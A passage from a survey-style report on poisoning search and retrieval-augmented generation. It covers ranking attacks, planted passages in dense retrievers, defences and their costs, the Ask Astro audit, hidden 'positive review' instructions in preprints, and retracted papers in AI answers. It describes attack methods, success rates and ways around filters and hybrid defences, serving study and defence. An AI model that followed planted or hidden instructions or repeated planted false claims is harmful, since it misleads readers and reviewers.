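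Detectors trained on known attacks do much better, as the survey by Liu, Zhang and colleagues found, but only until the attacker switches methods. A simpler option for some records in a library index may be to compare the repository's abstract with the publisher's version and examine any differences. This would work however natural the new wording sounds, but not if the publisher had made the change.

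### Limiting what attackers can learn

PRADA uses the ranker's results twice, first to train the substitute and then to check each new word. A service could therefore cap the number of searches, as Ex Libris does for its research assistant, or show fewer results. The table gives some idea of how much these limits would help. It shows the share of passages in the EMPRA tests that rose from between 51st and 100th place into the top ten.

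| What guided the attack | Reached the top ten |
|---|---|
| EMPRA with a substitute trained on results for 6,837 queries | 95.6% |
| EMPRA with a substitute trained on results for 200 queries | 83.1% |
| EMPRA with one of four public models and no substitute | 74.3% to 85.2% |
| Pasting in the query, with no model at all | 86.9% |

Cutting the attacker's queries by 97% reduced EMPRA's success by only about an eighth. EMPRA still needs to see which passage ranks first for the target query, but any user can see that. Query limits should do more against PRADA, which checks the rank after every replacement, but they would do nothing against someone who pastes the target query into a document. Similarly, edits to short videos that were chosen on a stand-in model, without any queries to the real one, still gained 24 percentile points.

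A service can also give suspected attackers wrong answers. In October 2026, analysts reported that Google was doing something like this to rank trackers, programs that companies use to check where their sites appear in search results. *Nozzle's Poisoned Google SERPs*, a study by a company that sells rank trackers, covered 27.5 million results pages from 49 countries. Nozzle had enough earlier data to judge 17.8 million of them, according to *Google feeds rank trackers swapped results on 8% of pages, Nozzle finds* (Rijo, 2026). Nozzle classed 8.0% of pages since September 13 as altered, compared with 0.17% before.

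The altered pages looked normal, but most of the usual sites were missing. Nozzle counted a page as altered if it contained fewer than half of the usual sites for that search and the missing sites later returned. *Nozzle's Google Plays Dumb* gives the example of a search for "easy strawberry jam" that returned pages about a television series called *Easy*.

Google had made no public statement about the false results by October 19, but the analysts thought they were aimed at companies that copy search results in bulk for AI systems. Montti (2026), in *Google Is Poisoning Search Results For Rank Trackers*, wrote only that Google "may be" trying to deter such copying. A later article, *Google's AI Distillation Reports Add New Context To SERP Poisoning*, connected the altered pages with Google's reports on distillation, the training of one AI model on another's output. Nobody tested whether the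 false results made rankings harder to manipulate.

False rankings might mislead an attacker who uses a method like PRADA. A false drop in rank would make the attacker discard a useful word, and a false rise would make them keep a useless one. But the attacker could check the rank again. AccuRanker, a rank-tracking company, reported that Google altered the results for 40% of its first desktop requests on October 24. After the company's checks, only 3.2% of the desktop keywords in its sample still had a false first page.

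False results also mislead people who are not attacking anything. In Nozzle's data, the site a customer was tracking was missing from the top ten on 58.6% of altered pages, so its owner could easily think the site had really lost rank. Researchers could be misled too. The 2017 tests of fake visits to YouTube and other services used software to check the recommendation lists every 12 hours. If a service gave such software false lists, outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether an attack had worked.

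## Planted passages in embedding-based retrieval

PRADA and EMPRA change a document that is already in the index, but in corpus poisoning the attacker adds a new passage and can choose every word. Against a dense retriever, the attacker tries to make the passage's embedding closer to people's queries than the embeddings of genuine passages are.

### How one passage can match many queries

Many dense retrievers score a passage by the dot product of its embedding and the query's. To compute it, they multiply the two lists of numbers entry by entry and add the results. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how the attack works.

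Suppose one query has the embedding (1, 0) and another has (0.8, 0.6). The best genuine passage for the first query lies at (0.80, −0.60) and scores 0.80. The best one for the second lies at (0.31, 0.95) and scores 0.82. An attacker then plants a passage at (0.95, 0.31):

- First query: 1 × 0.95 + 0 × 0.31 = 0.95
- Second query: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.31 ≈ 0.95

The planted passage ranks first for both queries, while each genuine passage scores only about 0.3 on the query that matches the other. A point close to many queries is called a hub. Some genuine passages are hubs by chance, but an attacker can create one deliberately by aiming for the average of the queries. Here the average is (0.9, 0.3), which points in almost the same direction as the planted passage.

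A single hub can't cover every subject. Suppose all query embeddings have length 1. If 100 of them were at right angles to each other, a passage with an embedding of length 1 could score at most 0.1 on all of them at once. The attacker can plant a separate passage for each group of similar queries, or look for a passage with a longer embedding. Dot products grow with length, so an embedding of length 3 that points 60 degrees away from a query scores 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, while no embedding of length 1 can score more than 1. Longer embeddings don't help against retrievers that use cosine similarity, which ignores length.

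### Nonsense passages in the top 20

Zhong, Huang and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023) that hubs work against real retrievers. An attacker cannot set an embedding directly and has to find words that produce it. Their program starts with a random passage of 50 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it picks one token, uses the retriever's parameters to shortlist 100 replacements, and keeps the one that most increases the average score for a group of similar queries. After 5,000 steps, the passage is mostly nonsense with a few relevant words.

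This is a white-box attack, and the attacker also needs a set of example queries. The researchers tested it offline on the MS MARCO passages and on 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, using the public Natural Questions set for the latter. They counted a success when at least one planted passage reached the top 20 for a query the attacker had not seen.

On Natural Questions, one planted passage succeeded for 84% of queries against the Contriever retriever, and 50 passages succeeded for 99%. Against DPR, a retriever trained on the same kind of question, one passage never succeeded and 50 succeeded for 19%. With 500 planted passages, the attack worked on at least half of the queries for each of the five retrievers in the main test.

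Contriever did so badly largely because the planted passages had unusually long embeddings. Capping the length of every passage's embedding cut the success rate with 50 planted passages from 99.4% to 0.6% and lowered ordinary top-20 accuracy from 56.7% to 53.4%. A small language model could also tell the planted passages from genuine ones almost perfectly, and BM25 put none of them in its top 20.

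Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, largely confirmed these results. The one big discrepancy was for a version of Contriever with extra training on MS MARCO, where one passage succeeded for 48.4% of Natural Questions queries and the original paper had reported 0.5%. They suspect a typing error. They also cut the time needed to create a passage from four hours to 15 minutes by comparing it with the average of the queries instead of with each query in turn, so computing time is no longer much of a barrier.

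A nonsense passage can push a useful result off the list, but it contains no claim that could mislead a reader or a language model. Zhong and colleagues therefore also tried starting every passage with the same conspiracy-theory slogan. In an attack on Contriever with ten passages, adding the slogan reduced the success rate from 98% to 60%.

### Getting a language model to repeat a false claim

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) considered an attack on RAG systems in which the attacker picks a question and a false answer to it, such as "Tim Cook" for the question of who runs OpenAI. For the attack to succeed, the retriever must fetch the planted text for that question, and the language model must then give the false answer.

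Each planted text therefore has two parts. One resembles the question, and in the black-box version it is a copy of the question. The other makes the false claim in a way that would lead a language model to repeat it after reading that text alone. The black-box attacker knows nothing about the retriever, the language model or the other texts in the collection. With five planted texts per question among 2.7 million genuine ones, the attack still produced the false answer for 97% of the targeted Natural Questions queries.

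The overall success rate is the product of two rates. If a planted text reaches the model for 80% of questions, and the model repeats the claim in 70% of those cases, the attack succeeds for 56% of all questions. Zhong's percentages measure only retrieval, so they are not comparable with the 97%.

That figure also comes from a test that favors the attacker. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) reran PoisonedRAG with one planted passage per question and a collection of 361,000 passages. The false answer appeared in the output for 64% of questions, but an output can mention a false claim to reject it. GPT-4 judged that the output endorsed the claim for 48% of questions. Limiting the attacker to one passage is probably more realistic, and *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) imposes the same limit.

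Qian's own attack is designed to produce text that reads naturally. It starts with the genuine passage that ranks first for the question and replaces several words at a time, so that the passage will still rank well after the attacker adds to it. A language model then adds a sentence with the false claim in the style of the passage. Throughout, the attack rejects versions with high perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text.

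The planted passage ranked in the top ten for 84.6% of questions and in the top five for 76.8%. The answering model received the top five passages and endorsed the false answer for 57.5% of questions, or about three-quarters of the cases in which its input included the planted passage. It was less likely to do so when the claim contradicted a very well-known fact, such as the speed of light.

A perplexity filter caught only 8.7% of these passages. People with experience in language research rated 150 passages of each kind and flagged 14.7% of the planted passages as suspicious, compared with 7.3% of genuine passages, 56.7% of PoisonedRAG's and 83.3% of Zhong's. The sample was too small to tell whether the gap between 14.7% and 7.3% was due to chance.

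### Newer retrievers

Zhong's attack is much less effective on most newer retrievers. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) planted 50 passages against each of eight retrievers, six of them built on large language models. For five of the eight, the table shows how often at least one planted passage reached the top 20. The last three in the table are built on large language models.

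| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Linq | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3 | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| GTE | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Larger models seem harder to attack. On HotpotQA, a set of Wikipedia questions that require combining several facts, the attack success rate was 25.1% against the smallest Qwen3 model and 11.0% against the largest. On MS MARCO, retrievers whose embeddings all pointed in similar directions were easier to attack, which fits the geometry of hubs. However, the comparison covered only seven models, and the pattern was not clear on the other datasets. It is unclear why GTE did so well, because the details of its training are not public.

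A low success rate can also mean that the attacker's search stopped too early. In *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025), a similar word-by-word search against the Multilingual E5 retriever succeeded 16% of the time after 30 rounds and 90% after 100.

A model can also resist hubs but remain vulnerable to a passage written for one question. In the same study, the word-by-word search succeeded only 10% of the time against GTE Large, an earlier GTE model, but pasting the question into an irrelevant document succeeded 63% of the time.

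The success of a black-box attack seems to depend on the kind of passage planted. Li and colleagues tried the 2026 study's planted passages on retrievers other than the one they were made for, and fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded for every pair of models. Qian's passages, made with Contriever, reached the top ten for 57% to 73% of questions on five other retrievers, including commercial ones from OpenAI and Cohere. These passages probably transfer better because they are about the subject of the question, so any good retriever should rank them highly, while a nonsense passage exploits the quirks of one model. Neither study tested an attacker who first trains a surrogate of the target retriever, which Li and colleagues leave as an open threat.

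### Why a tiny share of planted documents says little

Papers on corpus poisoning often stress how few documents the attacker needs. Fifty passages among 2.7 million is about 0.002%. But Zhong and colleagues also put 50 passages made for Natural Questions into other collections, still with Contriever as the retriever, and the attack did worst where the planted share was largest:

| Collection | Genuine passages | Planted share | Success rate |
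|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 0.001% | 100% |
| FiQA (financial questions) | 57,638 | 0.09% | 94.1% |
| SCIDOCS (scientific papers) | 25,657 | 0.2% | 76.1% |
| ArguAna (arguments) | 8,674 | 0.6% | 69.6% |

Query type probably explains most of the difference. HotpotQA's queries resemble those used to develop the attack, while ArguAna's are whole arguments averaging 193 words.

Whether a planted passage is retrieved for a targeted question depends on how many genuine passages score higher. Suppose a library's index contains an invented study of fasting and blood pressure, and seven genuine studies match a student's question better, so the invented one ranks eighth. It would still rank eighth if the library added a million records on medieval history, even though the planted share of the index would shrink. Adding three better-matching studies of fasting and blood pressure would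 move it to eleventh, outside the top ten.

Qian's tests on collections of different sizes fit this explanation. As the collection grew from 100,000 passages to 21 million, the share of passages that were planted fell from 3.45% to 0.016%, but the share of questions for which the planted passage reached the top ten fell only from 86.4% to 74.2%. Most of the added passages were presumably about other subjects. The share of false answers fell more, from 59.8% to 41.5%, perhaps because the model also received better genuine passages.

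The easiest targets are therefore likely to be questions that few genuine documents answer, just as films with few ratings were the easiest to promote on MovieLens. The share of passages that are planted matters more when the attacker doesn't know what people will ask. Li and colleagues (2025) found that attacks made without example queries did more damage as the number of planted passages increased, and that planted passages equal to 0.01% of the collection were sometimes enough to worsen results.

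*Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) compared attacks on two document collections. Each attack used a pair of documents, one with harmful instructions and one that linked them to ordinary topics. To succeed, the retriever had to return both documents for the target question but return them for fewer than 30% of harmless queries, so that they stayed hidden from most other users. On 67,941 posts from a computer security forum, both documents reached the top five in 19 of 50 attacks, but they also stayed hidden in only three.

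On a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles, the retriever returned both planted documents in all 25 attacks. But it also returned them for more than 90% of the harmless queries, so Thornton counted all 25 attacks as failures and concluded that the collection protected against them. That is true only if the attacker needs to stay hidden. An encyclopedia has few articles about bypassing a login system, so few other documents matched security-related queries as well as the planted ones did, and users would have seen the planted documents more often than on the forum.

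### Diluting or masking the planted text

The simplest defence is to remove passages with high perplexity. This catches nonsense text but fails when the attacker writes fluently. In tests by Pathmanathan and colleagues, genuine documents averaged a perplexity of 143, while documents that a language model had rewritten for the attacker averaged 74 or less, so a strict filter would delete the genuine documents first.

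Their own two defences look for documents that match a query because of one small part. RAGPart works in four steps:

1. Split every document into five fragments and compute an embedding for each.
2. Average the embeddings of every possible set of three fragments, which gives ten embeddings per document.
3. Search ten times, each time using a different set.
4. Return the documents that appear most often in the ten lists.

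Suppose an attacker adds query-like text to one of a document's three fragments. That fragment scores 0.9 and the other two score 0.1 and 0.2, so the average embedding scores 0.4. A genuine document that stays on the subject might have fragments that score 0.6, 0.65 and 0.7, for an average of 0.65.

RAGMask instead checks documents after retrieval. It fetches more documents than the system needs, hides one short stretch of text at a time, and recalculates the document's score. If hiding a stretch makes the score drop sharply, RAGMask removes that stretch. It then ranks the cleaned documents again.

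The table shows results on Natural Questions against the hardest attack, in which a trained language model rewrites an irrelevant document so that the retriever returns it. "Ordinary success" is the share of queries for which the system found at least one relevant document when there was no attack.

| Retriever | Attack success: no defence | RAGPart | RAGMask | Ordinary success: no defence | RAGPart | RAGMask |
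|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 91% | 6% | 8% | 78% | 54% | 69% |
| ANCE | 79% | 3% | 8% | 55% | 18% | 35% |
| Multilingual E5 | 81% | 7% | 4% | 94% | 76% | 80% |
| GTE Large | 70% | 5% | 7% | 69% | 49% | 59% |

Both defences stopped nearly all the attacks, but ordinary success fell by 9 to 37 percentage points, even though Pathmanathan and colleagues describe the defences as preserving the usefulness of the search. RAGMask probably hurts genuine documents because the sentence that answers a question also contributes most to the score.

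Operators can adjust how strict RAGMask is. On the financial questions, the strictest setting cut attack success from 95% to 7% and ordinary success from 74% to 66%. A looser setting lowered ordinary success by only one point but let 28% of attacks succeed.

RAGPart needs ten embeddings for each document, which would take a lot of computation for an index of billions of documents. RAGMask adds work to each search instead. If it checks 20 documents of 300 tokens each and hides ten tokens at a time, it computes 600 extra embeddings per query. Scattering the added words throughout a document did little to help the attacker, but the researchers did not test an attack optimised to get past either defence.

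Neither defence can stop a document that is false but on topic. The researchers give the example of a text that places Mount Everest in Spain, which is still about the mountain's location. An invented study of fasting would also get through unless the operator checked its facts or source.

### Penalising fragile matches

Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026) propose *ProGRank*, a defence that changes the ranking of passages but not their text. They assume that an optimised passage often owes its high score to a few fragile features. ProGRank tests each candidate passage 20 times, randomly hiding some words and switching off parts of the retriever. Each time, it calculates how the score would respond to small changes in a few of the retriever's parameters. It lowers a passage's score if these responses vary a lot, and the penalty is largest for passages near the top of the ranking.

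The researchers tested the ProGRank defence against three attacks on three datasets. Without a defence, the language model gave the attacker's answer to 76–91% of questions, depending on the dataset. With ProGRank the rate was 0%, and it rose to 1.6–3.4% when the researchers designed the attacks to evade ProGRank.

The effect on ordinary answers varied by dataset. On a scale from 0 to 1, answer quality fell from 0.44 to 0.30 on HotpotQA and from 0.24 to 0.20 on MS MARCO, but rose from 0.18 to 0.23 on Natural Questions. ProGRank took 4.7 seconds per query on average, which is slow for a search engine.

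These results come from 100 queries per dataset, each with only 50 genuine passages to rank, so they may not hold for a full search engine.

Blocking the false answer doesn't guarantee that the model gives the right one. During attacks on Natural Questions, the model answered 38% of questions correctly with ProGRank and 57% with GRADA, an earlier reranking defence. GRADA let 5.5% of the attacks through and took 0.9 seconds per query. An operator who cares more about correct answers than about blocking every attack might prefer GRADA.

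### Combining keywords and embeddings

Many search systems already combine BM25 with embeddings because it improves their results. Thornton tested whether this also stops planted documents, using the formula

score = α × embedding score + (1 − α) × keyword score

with both scores scaled to run from 0 to 1. If α is 0.7, a planted document with a perfect embedding score and no matching keywords gets 0.70. A genuine one with scores of 0.8 and 0.7 gets 0.77 and ranks higher.

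On the security forum, the share of attacks in which the retriever returned both planted documents fell from 38% to 0% at all three values of α. Thornton then optimised the documents for both scores at once, and the retriever returned both documents in all 25 attacks. Between 20% and 44% of these attacks also stayed hidden, compared with 6% in the original embedding-only test.

The test of the new attacks used a sample of only 2,000 forum posts, so the two tests are not directly comparable. The results still suggest that an attacker who knows about the keyword step can get past it. Thornton recommends giving keywords at least half of the weight, but the adapted attack was most successful when keywords had the most weight. The study did not measure the effect on ordinary searches.

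The defence is weaker against text that reads naturally. In Qian's tests, adding BM25 only reduced the share of false answers from 57.5% to 52.3%, probably because a fluent passage about the question already contains many of the question's words.

### Checks at the answering stage

Even if a planted passage gets through, the system can limit its influence on the answer. Qian tested a method based on an earlier design called RobustRAG. The language model answers the question once for each retrieved passage, using only that passage, and the system returns the most common answer. If the model reads five passages and one is planted, the false answer gets one vote and should lose whenever two genuine passages agree on another answer.

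The table compares this with the other defences in Qian's tests on Natural Questions. The reranker is neural, and the adapting attacker knew which reranker the system used and optimised the planted passages against it.

| Defence | False answers | With an adapting attacker | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | – | – |
| Reranker | 46.8% | 51.2% | 0.12 seconds |
| BM25 and reranker | 41.5% | 44.1% | 0.12 seconds for the reranker |
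| Vote among five passages | 38.2% | Not tested | 5 times as long in total |
| Vote among ten passages | 31.4% | Not tested | 10 times as long in total |
| BM25, reranker and vote among five | 25.6% | Not tested | 6 times as long in total |
| BM25, reranker and vote among ten | 21.3% | Not tested | 11 times as long in total |

Voting helped, but less than the arithmetic implies. The dataset lists an average of only 1.2 relevant passages per question, so many questions may not have had two genuine passages with the right answer. Voting would also do little against PoisonedRAG's five planted texts, which could form a majority by themselves.

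Qian does not report how voting affected ordinary questions. Pathmanathan and colleagues object that voting assumes each passage alone is enough to answer the question. It would probably do badly on questions like HotpotQA's, where the answer depends on facts from several passages.

Some of the remaining false answers may not be due to the attack. In a control test without defences, Qian planted passages that did not contain the false claim, and GPT-4 still judged that 21.3% of the outputs endorsed it, the same rate as with the strongest combination of defences. It is unclear how many of these were errors by GPT-4 and how many were wrong answers that happened to match the attacker's.

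The choice of language model also matters. Thornton gave five models the planted documents directly, along with genuine documents, so this test measured only whether a model would use the planted ones. A count based on matching words and patterns found that GPT-5.3 passed on the harmful instructions in 7 of 15 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 9 and Llama 4 in 14. But when another model judged whether the answers were unsafe, it flagged five of GPT-5.3's and only one of Claude's. The two measures ranked GPT-5.3 and Claude differently because Claude often discussed the planted text without giving instructions that someone could follow.

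## AI research assistants over library and document collections

Researchers usually test planted passages on a stored collection to which they can add anything. An attacker targeting a working research assistant first has to get a document into its collection. How hard this is depends on who supplies the documents and who checks them, and the lasting damage depends on whether anyone can remove a false one.

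### What Primo Research Assistant searches

Primo Research Assistant, a library tool, answers questions by summarising five records from the Central Discovery Index. According to Ex Libris, it uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini model. Users must log in, and they can limit a search by date or to peer-reviewed work. The assistant treats each question separately and may answer a repeated question differently.

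It does not use the whole index. Ex Libris lists these exclusions:

- newspaper articles and other news content
- most subscription databases of abstracts
- records with too little metadata or no usable abstract
- documents marked as withdrawn or retracted, and retraction notices
- anything from Elsevier, JSTOR, Condé Nast or DataCite, even if it arrives through another supplier

The assistant also leaves out a library's local collections, according to *Primo VE Research Assistant* (2024), a set of notes from CARLI, a consortium of Illinois libraries. The list of exclusions changes. In 2025 Birkhoff, a librarian in Düsseldorf, named the American Psychological Association among the excluded providers, but Ex Libris no longer lists it as excluded.

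DataCite registers identifiers for datasets and other items in repositories, so excluding it probably keeps out some material that authors upload themselves. Excluding Elsevier and JSTOR could help an attacker by removing genuine studies that compete with a fake one. If seven studies outrank the invented study of fasting and four of them are in Elsevier journals, the exclusion moves the invented study from eighth place to fourth, which puts it in the summary. Joining the rewordings of a question with OR may also help the attacker, since a document has to match only one of them.

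These risks are inferences from the design. No one appears to have published a test of Primo Research Assistant with planted documents.

### Who can add a document

Scopus AI, Elsevier's assistant, answers from the curated Scopus database, so an attacker would have to get a false paper into an approved journal, which is much harder than uploading a file. Other assistants accept almost any document. The "Deep Research" modes of ChatGPT and Gemini search the open web, and Google's NotebookLM uses only the files a user uploads.

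| Assistant | Who can add a document | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Scopus AI | Authors whose papers an approved journal accepts | Journal selection and peer review |
| Primo Research Assistant | Publishers, aggregators and repositories, and the authors who submit work to them | Varies by supplier |
| Deep Research modes | Anyone with a website | No consistent check |
| NotebookLM | The user, or whoever gave the user the file | The user's own judgement |

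Flinders University's *Primo Research Assistant* says that the index covers publishers who have agreed to let the assistant use their content. These agreements don't show that the content is accurate. An announcement on Library Learning Space (2025) says that the assistant's sister product for another Ex Libris search system offers only content "vetted by libraries" and Ex Libris. Presumably, they vet suppliers and collections rather than individual papers.

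Preprint servers do some checking. Under arXiv's *Submission Guidelines*, authors must register, new authors may need an endorsement from an established one, and moderators check that a paper is appropriate and on topic. But moderation is not peer review, so a competently written paper with invented data could pass.

### The Ask Astro audit

On July 5, 2024, the security company Trail of Bits published *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app*, which describes four faults in Ask Astro, a document question-answering chatbot. Ask Astro answers technical questions about Apache Airflow, an open-source program for scheduling data processing. Astronomer, a company that sells Airflow services, built the chatbot partly as an example for other developers to copy.

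Ask Astro's sources include official documentation and material written by outsiders, such as threads on the programming forum Stack Overflow and issues on GitHub, where users report and discuss bugs. According to a copy of the project's description on Ecosyste.ms, the system rewords each question in two ways and fetches up to 100 documents for each of the three versions. It keeps the best eight, and a language model then discards any that seem irrelevant. These steps test documents for relevance but not for accuracy.

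The most serious fault was that Ask Astro kept its own copies of documents after the originals had disappeared, and its staff had no tools for reviewing or deleting them. An attacker could post a fake discussion just before the system collected new documents and delete it just afterwards. Forum moderators would probably never notice, but the chatbot could use the discussion indefinitely. The only quality check skipped Stack Overflow answers with a score of zero or lower, and otherwise the system gave a stranger's comment the same authority as the official documentation.

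The attack through GitHub issues involved two bugs. First, a clean-up rule removed too much text, so a commenter could make the software drop the whole discussion above their comment. Second, the software joined each issue and its comments into one block of text that included the authors' names. A comment could imitate this layout and pass for a separate issue written by Astronomer's staff, so a rule to trust only staff would have failed.

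| Fault | Severity | Suggested repair | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No moderation or deletion | High | Delete copies when the originals go, and have people review the database | No repair reported |
| Bugs in processing GitHub issues | Low | Test each processing step with unusual and hostile text | Trail of Bits reports a repair |
| Poorly filtered database queries that could expose private documents stored alongside public ones | Medium | Check every connection between components for possible attacks | Repaired in the database's client software |
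| Questions that make the rewording model produce too much text, which raises costs | Low | Limit how much each user can ask | Astronomer said it already had limits |

The GitHub repair may be incomplete. Its title in Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / astronomer/ask-astro issues and pull requests* mentions only the removal of too much text, not the forged issues. The four later entries don't mention deletion or moderation either, although Astronomer could have changed its live service without a public entry.

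Trail of Bits thought the lack of moderation was understandable in a demonstration project. But it expected many developers to start from Ask Astro's design, and they could copy the lack of moderation too. The audit describes what an attacker could do but reports no real attacks or success rates.

Ask Astro saves a question and answer as a possible source for later answers if a user marks the answer as correct and a language model rates it as helpful, public and on topic. An attacker might therefore plant a false document, ask about it and approve the result. The false answer could then stay in the database even after someone deleted the document. This risk is an inference from the project's description, not one of the four findings, and nobody appears to have tested it.

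### Hidden instructions in preprints

In 2025 reporters found that some authors had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, usually in white or tiny type. Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) counted 17 such preprints on arXiv, from 14 institutions in eight countries. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) found 18. Ten contained instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three listed strengths to praise and minor weaknesses to mention.

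Lin searched for phrases from known examples, so the count is a minimum. The same searches found nothing on the preprint servers SSRN, PsyArXiv, bioRxiv and medRxiv. Authors may also have hidden instructions in the copies they sent to journals or conferences and removed them before posting the papers publicly.

One author planned to withdraw a paper, while another defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin doubts this defence because someone setting a real trap would not need to ask for praise. Wu (2025) reports in *Researchers are cheating peer review by hiding AI prompts in papers* that the Stevens Institute of Technology was reviewing a case under its policies. A co-author of two of the papers said a colleague had added the instructions without his knowledge.

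There is less evidence of how repositories responded. arXiv does not appear to have announced a rule specifically about hidden instructions. It keeps announced papers on the permanent record, though it can withdraw those that break its policies. CERN Courier (2026) reported in July that authors who submit unchecked AI output, such as invented references, risk a year's suspension from arXiv. That rule would not necessarily cover deliberately hidden instructions.

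The evidence is mixed on whether the hidden instructions work. Lin cites a study in which manipulated papers' average review scores rose from 5.34 to 7.99. In Lin's own test, however, hidden instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism. *Publish to Perish* (2025) found no clear benefit from one of the instructions found on arXiv, partly because the model's review was already positive without it.

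Conference organisers have since used the same trick to catch reviewers. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) describes how the organisers of this large machine-learning conference hid instructions in submitted papers that would subtly alter any AI-written review. They caught reviewers this way and removed the reviews that broke the rules. Some models therefore follow hidden text in real use, but the organisers could not calculate a success rate because they did not know how many AI-written reviews they had missed. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, also hid instructions in papers. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, one reviewer saw them after converting a file to Word and at first rejected the paper because he blamed its authors.

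All of this concerns AI reviewers that read whole papers. Primo Research Assistant sends its model only abstracts and metadata, so an instruction hidden in a paper's introduction or appendix should not reach it. An instruction in the abstract would reach the model, but readers who opened the source could see it too. Assistants that read full PDFs are probably more exposed to hidden instructions. No published test appears to show whether any library assistant follows such instructions.

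Software can find much of this hidden text by comparing a PDF's stored text with the text read from an image of each page. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) tested several tools that convert PDFs to text. Those that read the stored text passed on white and tiny words as ordinary text, while software that read an image of the page did not extract invisible words. Lin recommends comparing the two versions and examining any differences. This would not catch an instruction in ordinary visible type, and reading every page of a large collection as an image would take a lot of computation.

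### Retracted papers in AI answers

Planting false papers in a library's index to test its assistant would risk misleading real readers. Testing with retracted papers is safer, because many are already in the index and are publicly recorded as retracted.

Tay's *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* tests several assistants with questions made from the titles of two retracted papers, one whose retraction had attracted wide attention and one whose retraction had attracted very little. Primo Research Assistant summarised both papers without mentioning the retractions. Scopus AI left the well-known paper out of its results.

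Tay's tests apparently took place in 2025, and Ex Libris now lists retracted documents among its exclusions. The exclusion may be newer than the tests, or it may not have worked. Missing data does not seem to explain the failure, because Tay notes that Primo's own record flagged the retraction. A library could check whether the exclusion works now by repeating Tay's questions.

Other assistants were inconsistent. Ai2 ScholarQA, from the Allen Institute for AI, mentioned the well-known retraction but missed the obscure one, probably because it relied on what later papers had written about the study. Undermind mentioned only the obscure retraction, because its data included the word "retracted" only in that paper's title. The Deep Research modes of ChatGPT and Gemini recognised both retractions, finding the obscure one in a Retraction Watch post. Access to the open web helped them here, although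 it is also the easiest collection to add false documents to.

Uploaded files caused more problems. When Tay uploaded a paper with "RETRACTED" printed across its pages, NotebookLM, ChatGPT and Gemini all summarised it without a warning.

*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Hammer, 2026) describes a larger test of nine free tools on 15 retracted articles, run between June and September 2025. For each article, the researchers asked for an overview of its topic, a list of relevant papers and a summary, then asked whether a journal had retracted it and why.

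| Tool | All five answers correct, out of 15 | Retracted article in an overview without a warning, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The last three tools, all designed for research, did worst. Their zeros look especially bad because one wrong answer out of five counted as failure, and an answer that called an article "heavily criticized" without mentioning its retraction was wrong. The overview column is closer to what an ordinary reader would encounter, but it makes tools that find few papers look better than they are, since a tool cannot cite an article it has missed. Ten of the articles were the most cited retracted papers on record, so they were probably easier than usual to find and to recognise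 as retracted.

In June 2025, MIT Technology Review asked research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers. According to beSpacific, Elicit cited five of them, Perplexity cited 11, and Ai2 ScholarQA cited 17.

A language model's memory is a poor substitute for checking whether an article has been retracted. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles. The models wrongly classified the articles as not retracted in 82% to 88% of cases. There were only 28 false alarms among 34,070 sound articles. An earlier study by Thelwall and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT would mention such problems unprompted. According to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, they asked it to evaluate 217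 retracted or questioned articles 30 times each, and none of the 6,510 reports mentioned the concerns.

These studies measured how often tools repeat discredited work that is already in circulation, and none involved an attacker. Such repetition could mislead readers, but the studies did not measure whether anyone acted on it. Checking for retractions would not catch newly invented papers, such as the fake PDFs in Google Scholar.

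### Controls for libraries and vendors

Checking papers against retraction data is the control with the best evidence. The Retraction Watch database is free to download, and Tay recommends that vendors use it to remove retracted papers before the model writes its answer. Scopus AI's result suggests that this works, though it rests on one paper. If retracted papers are removed, someone who asks about one by name may get no explanation. For such questions, Tay suggests including the paper with a clear label and giving the model the retraction notice. Ordinary software should add the label, because a model may leave it out.

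Source lists offer broader protection, but libraries have limited control over them. Ex Libris and the content providers decide most of what Primo Research Assistant searches. The assistant ignores a setting that libraries use to hide some e-books from ordinary searches. A narrower list also excludes good work, as the comparison of Scopus and Google Scholar citation counts showed.

Readers also need to know where a claim came from. Kong argues that libraries should show what an assistant searches and leaves out, and how it ranks the results. Primo Research Assistant already displays its five sources with their abstracts. The forged GitHub issues are a reason to store a document's author and origin separately from its text, so that nobody can forge them by writing them into the text. No study seems to have tested how many errors readers catch when they have this information.

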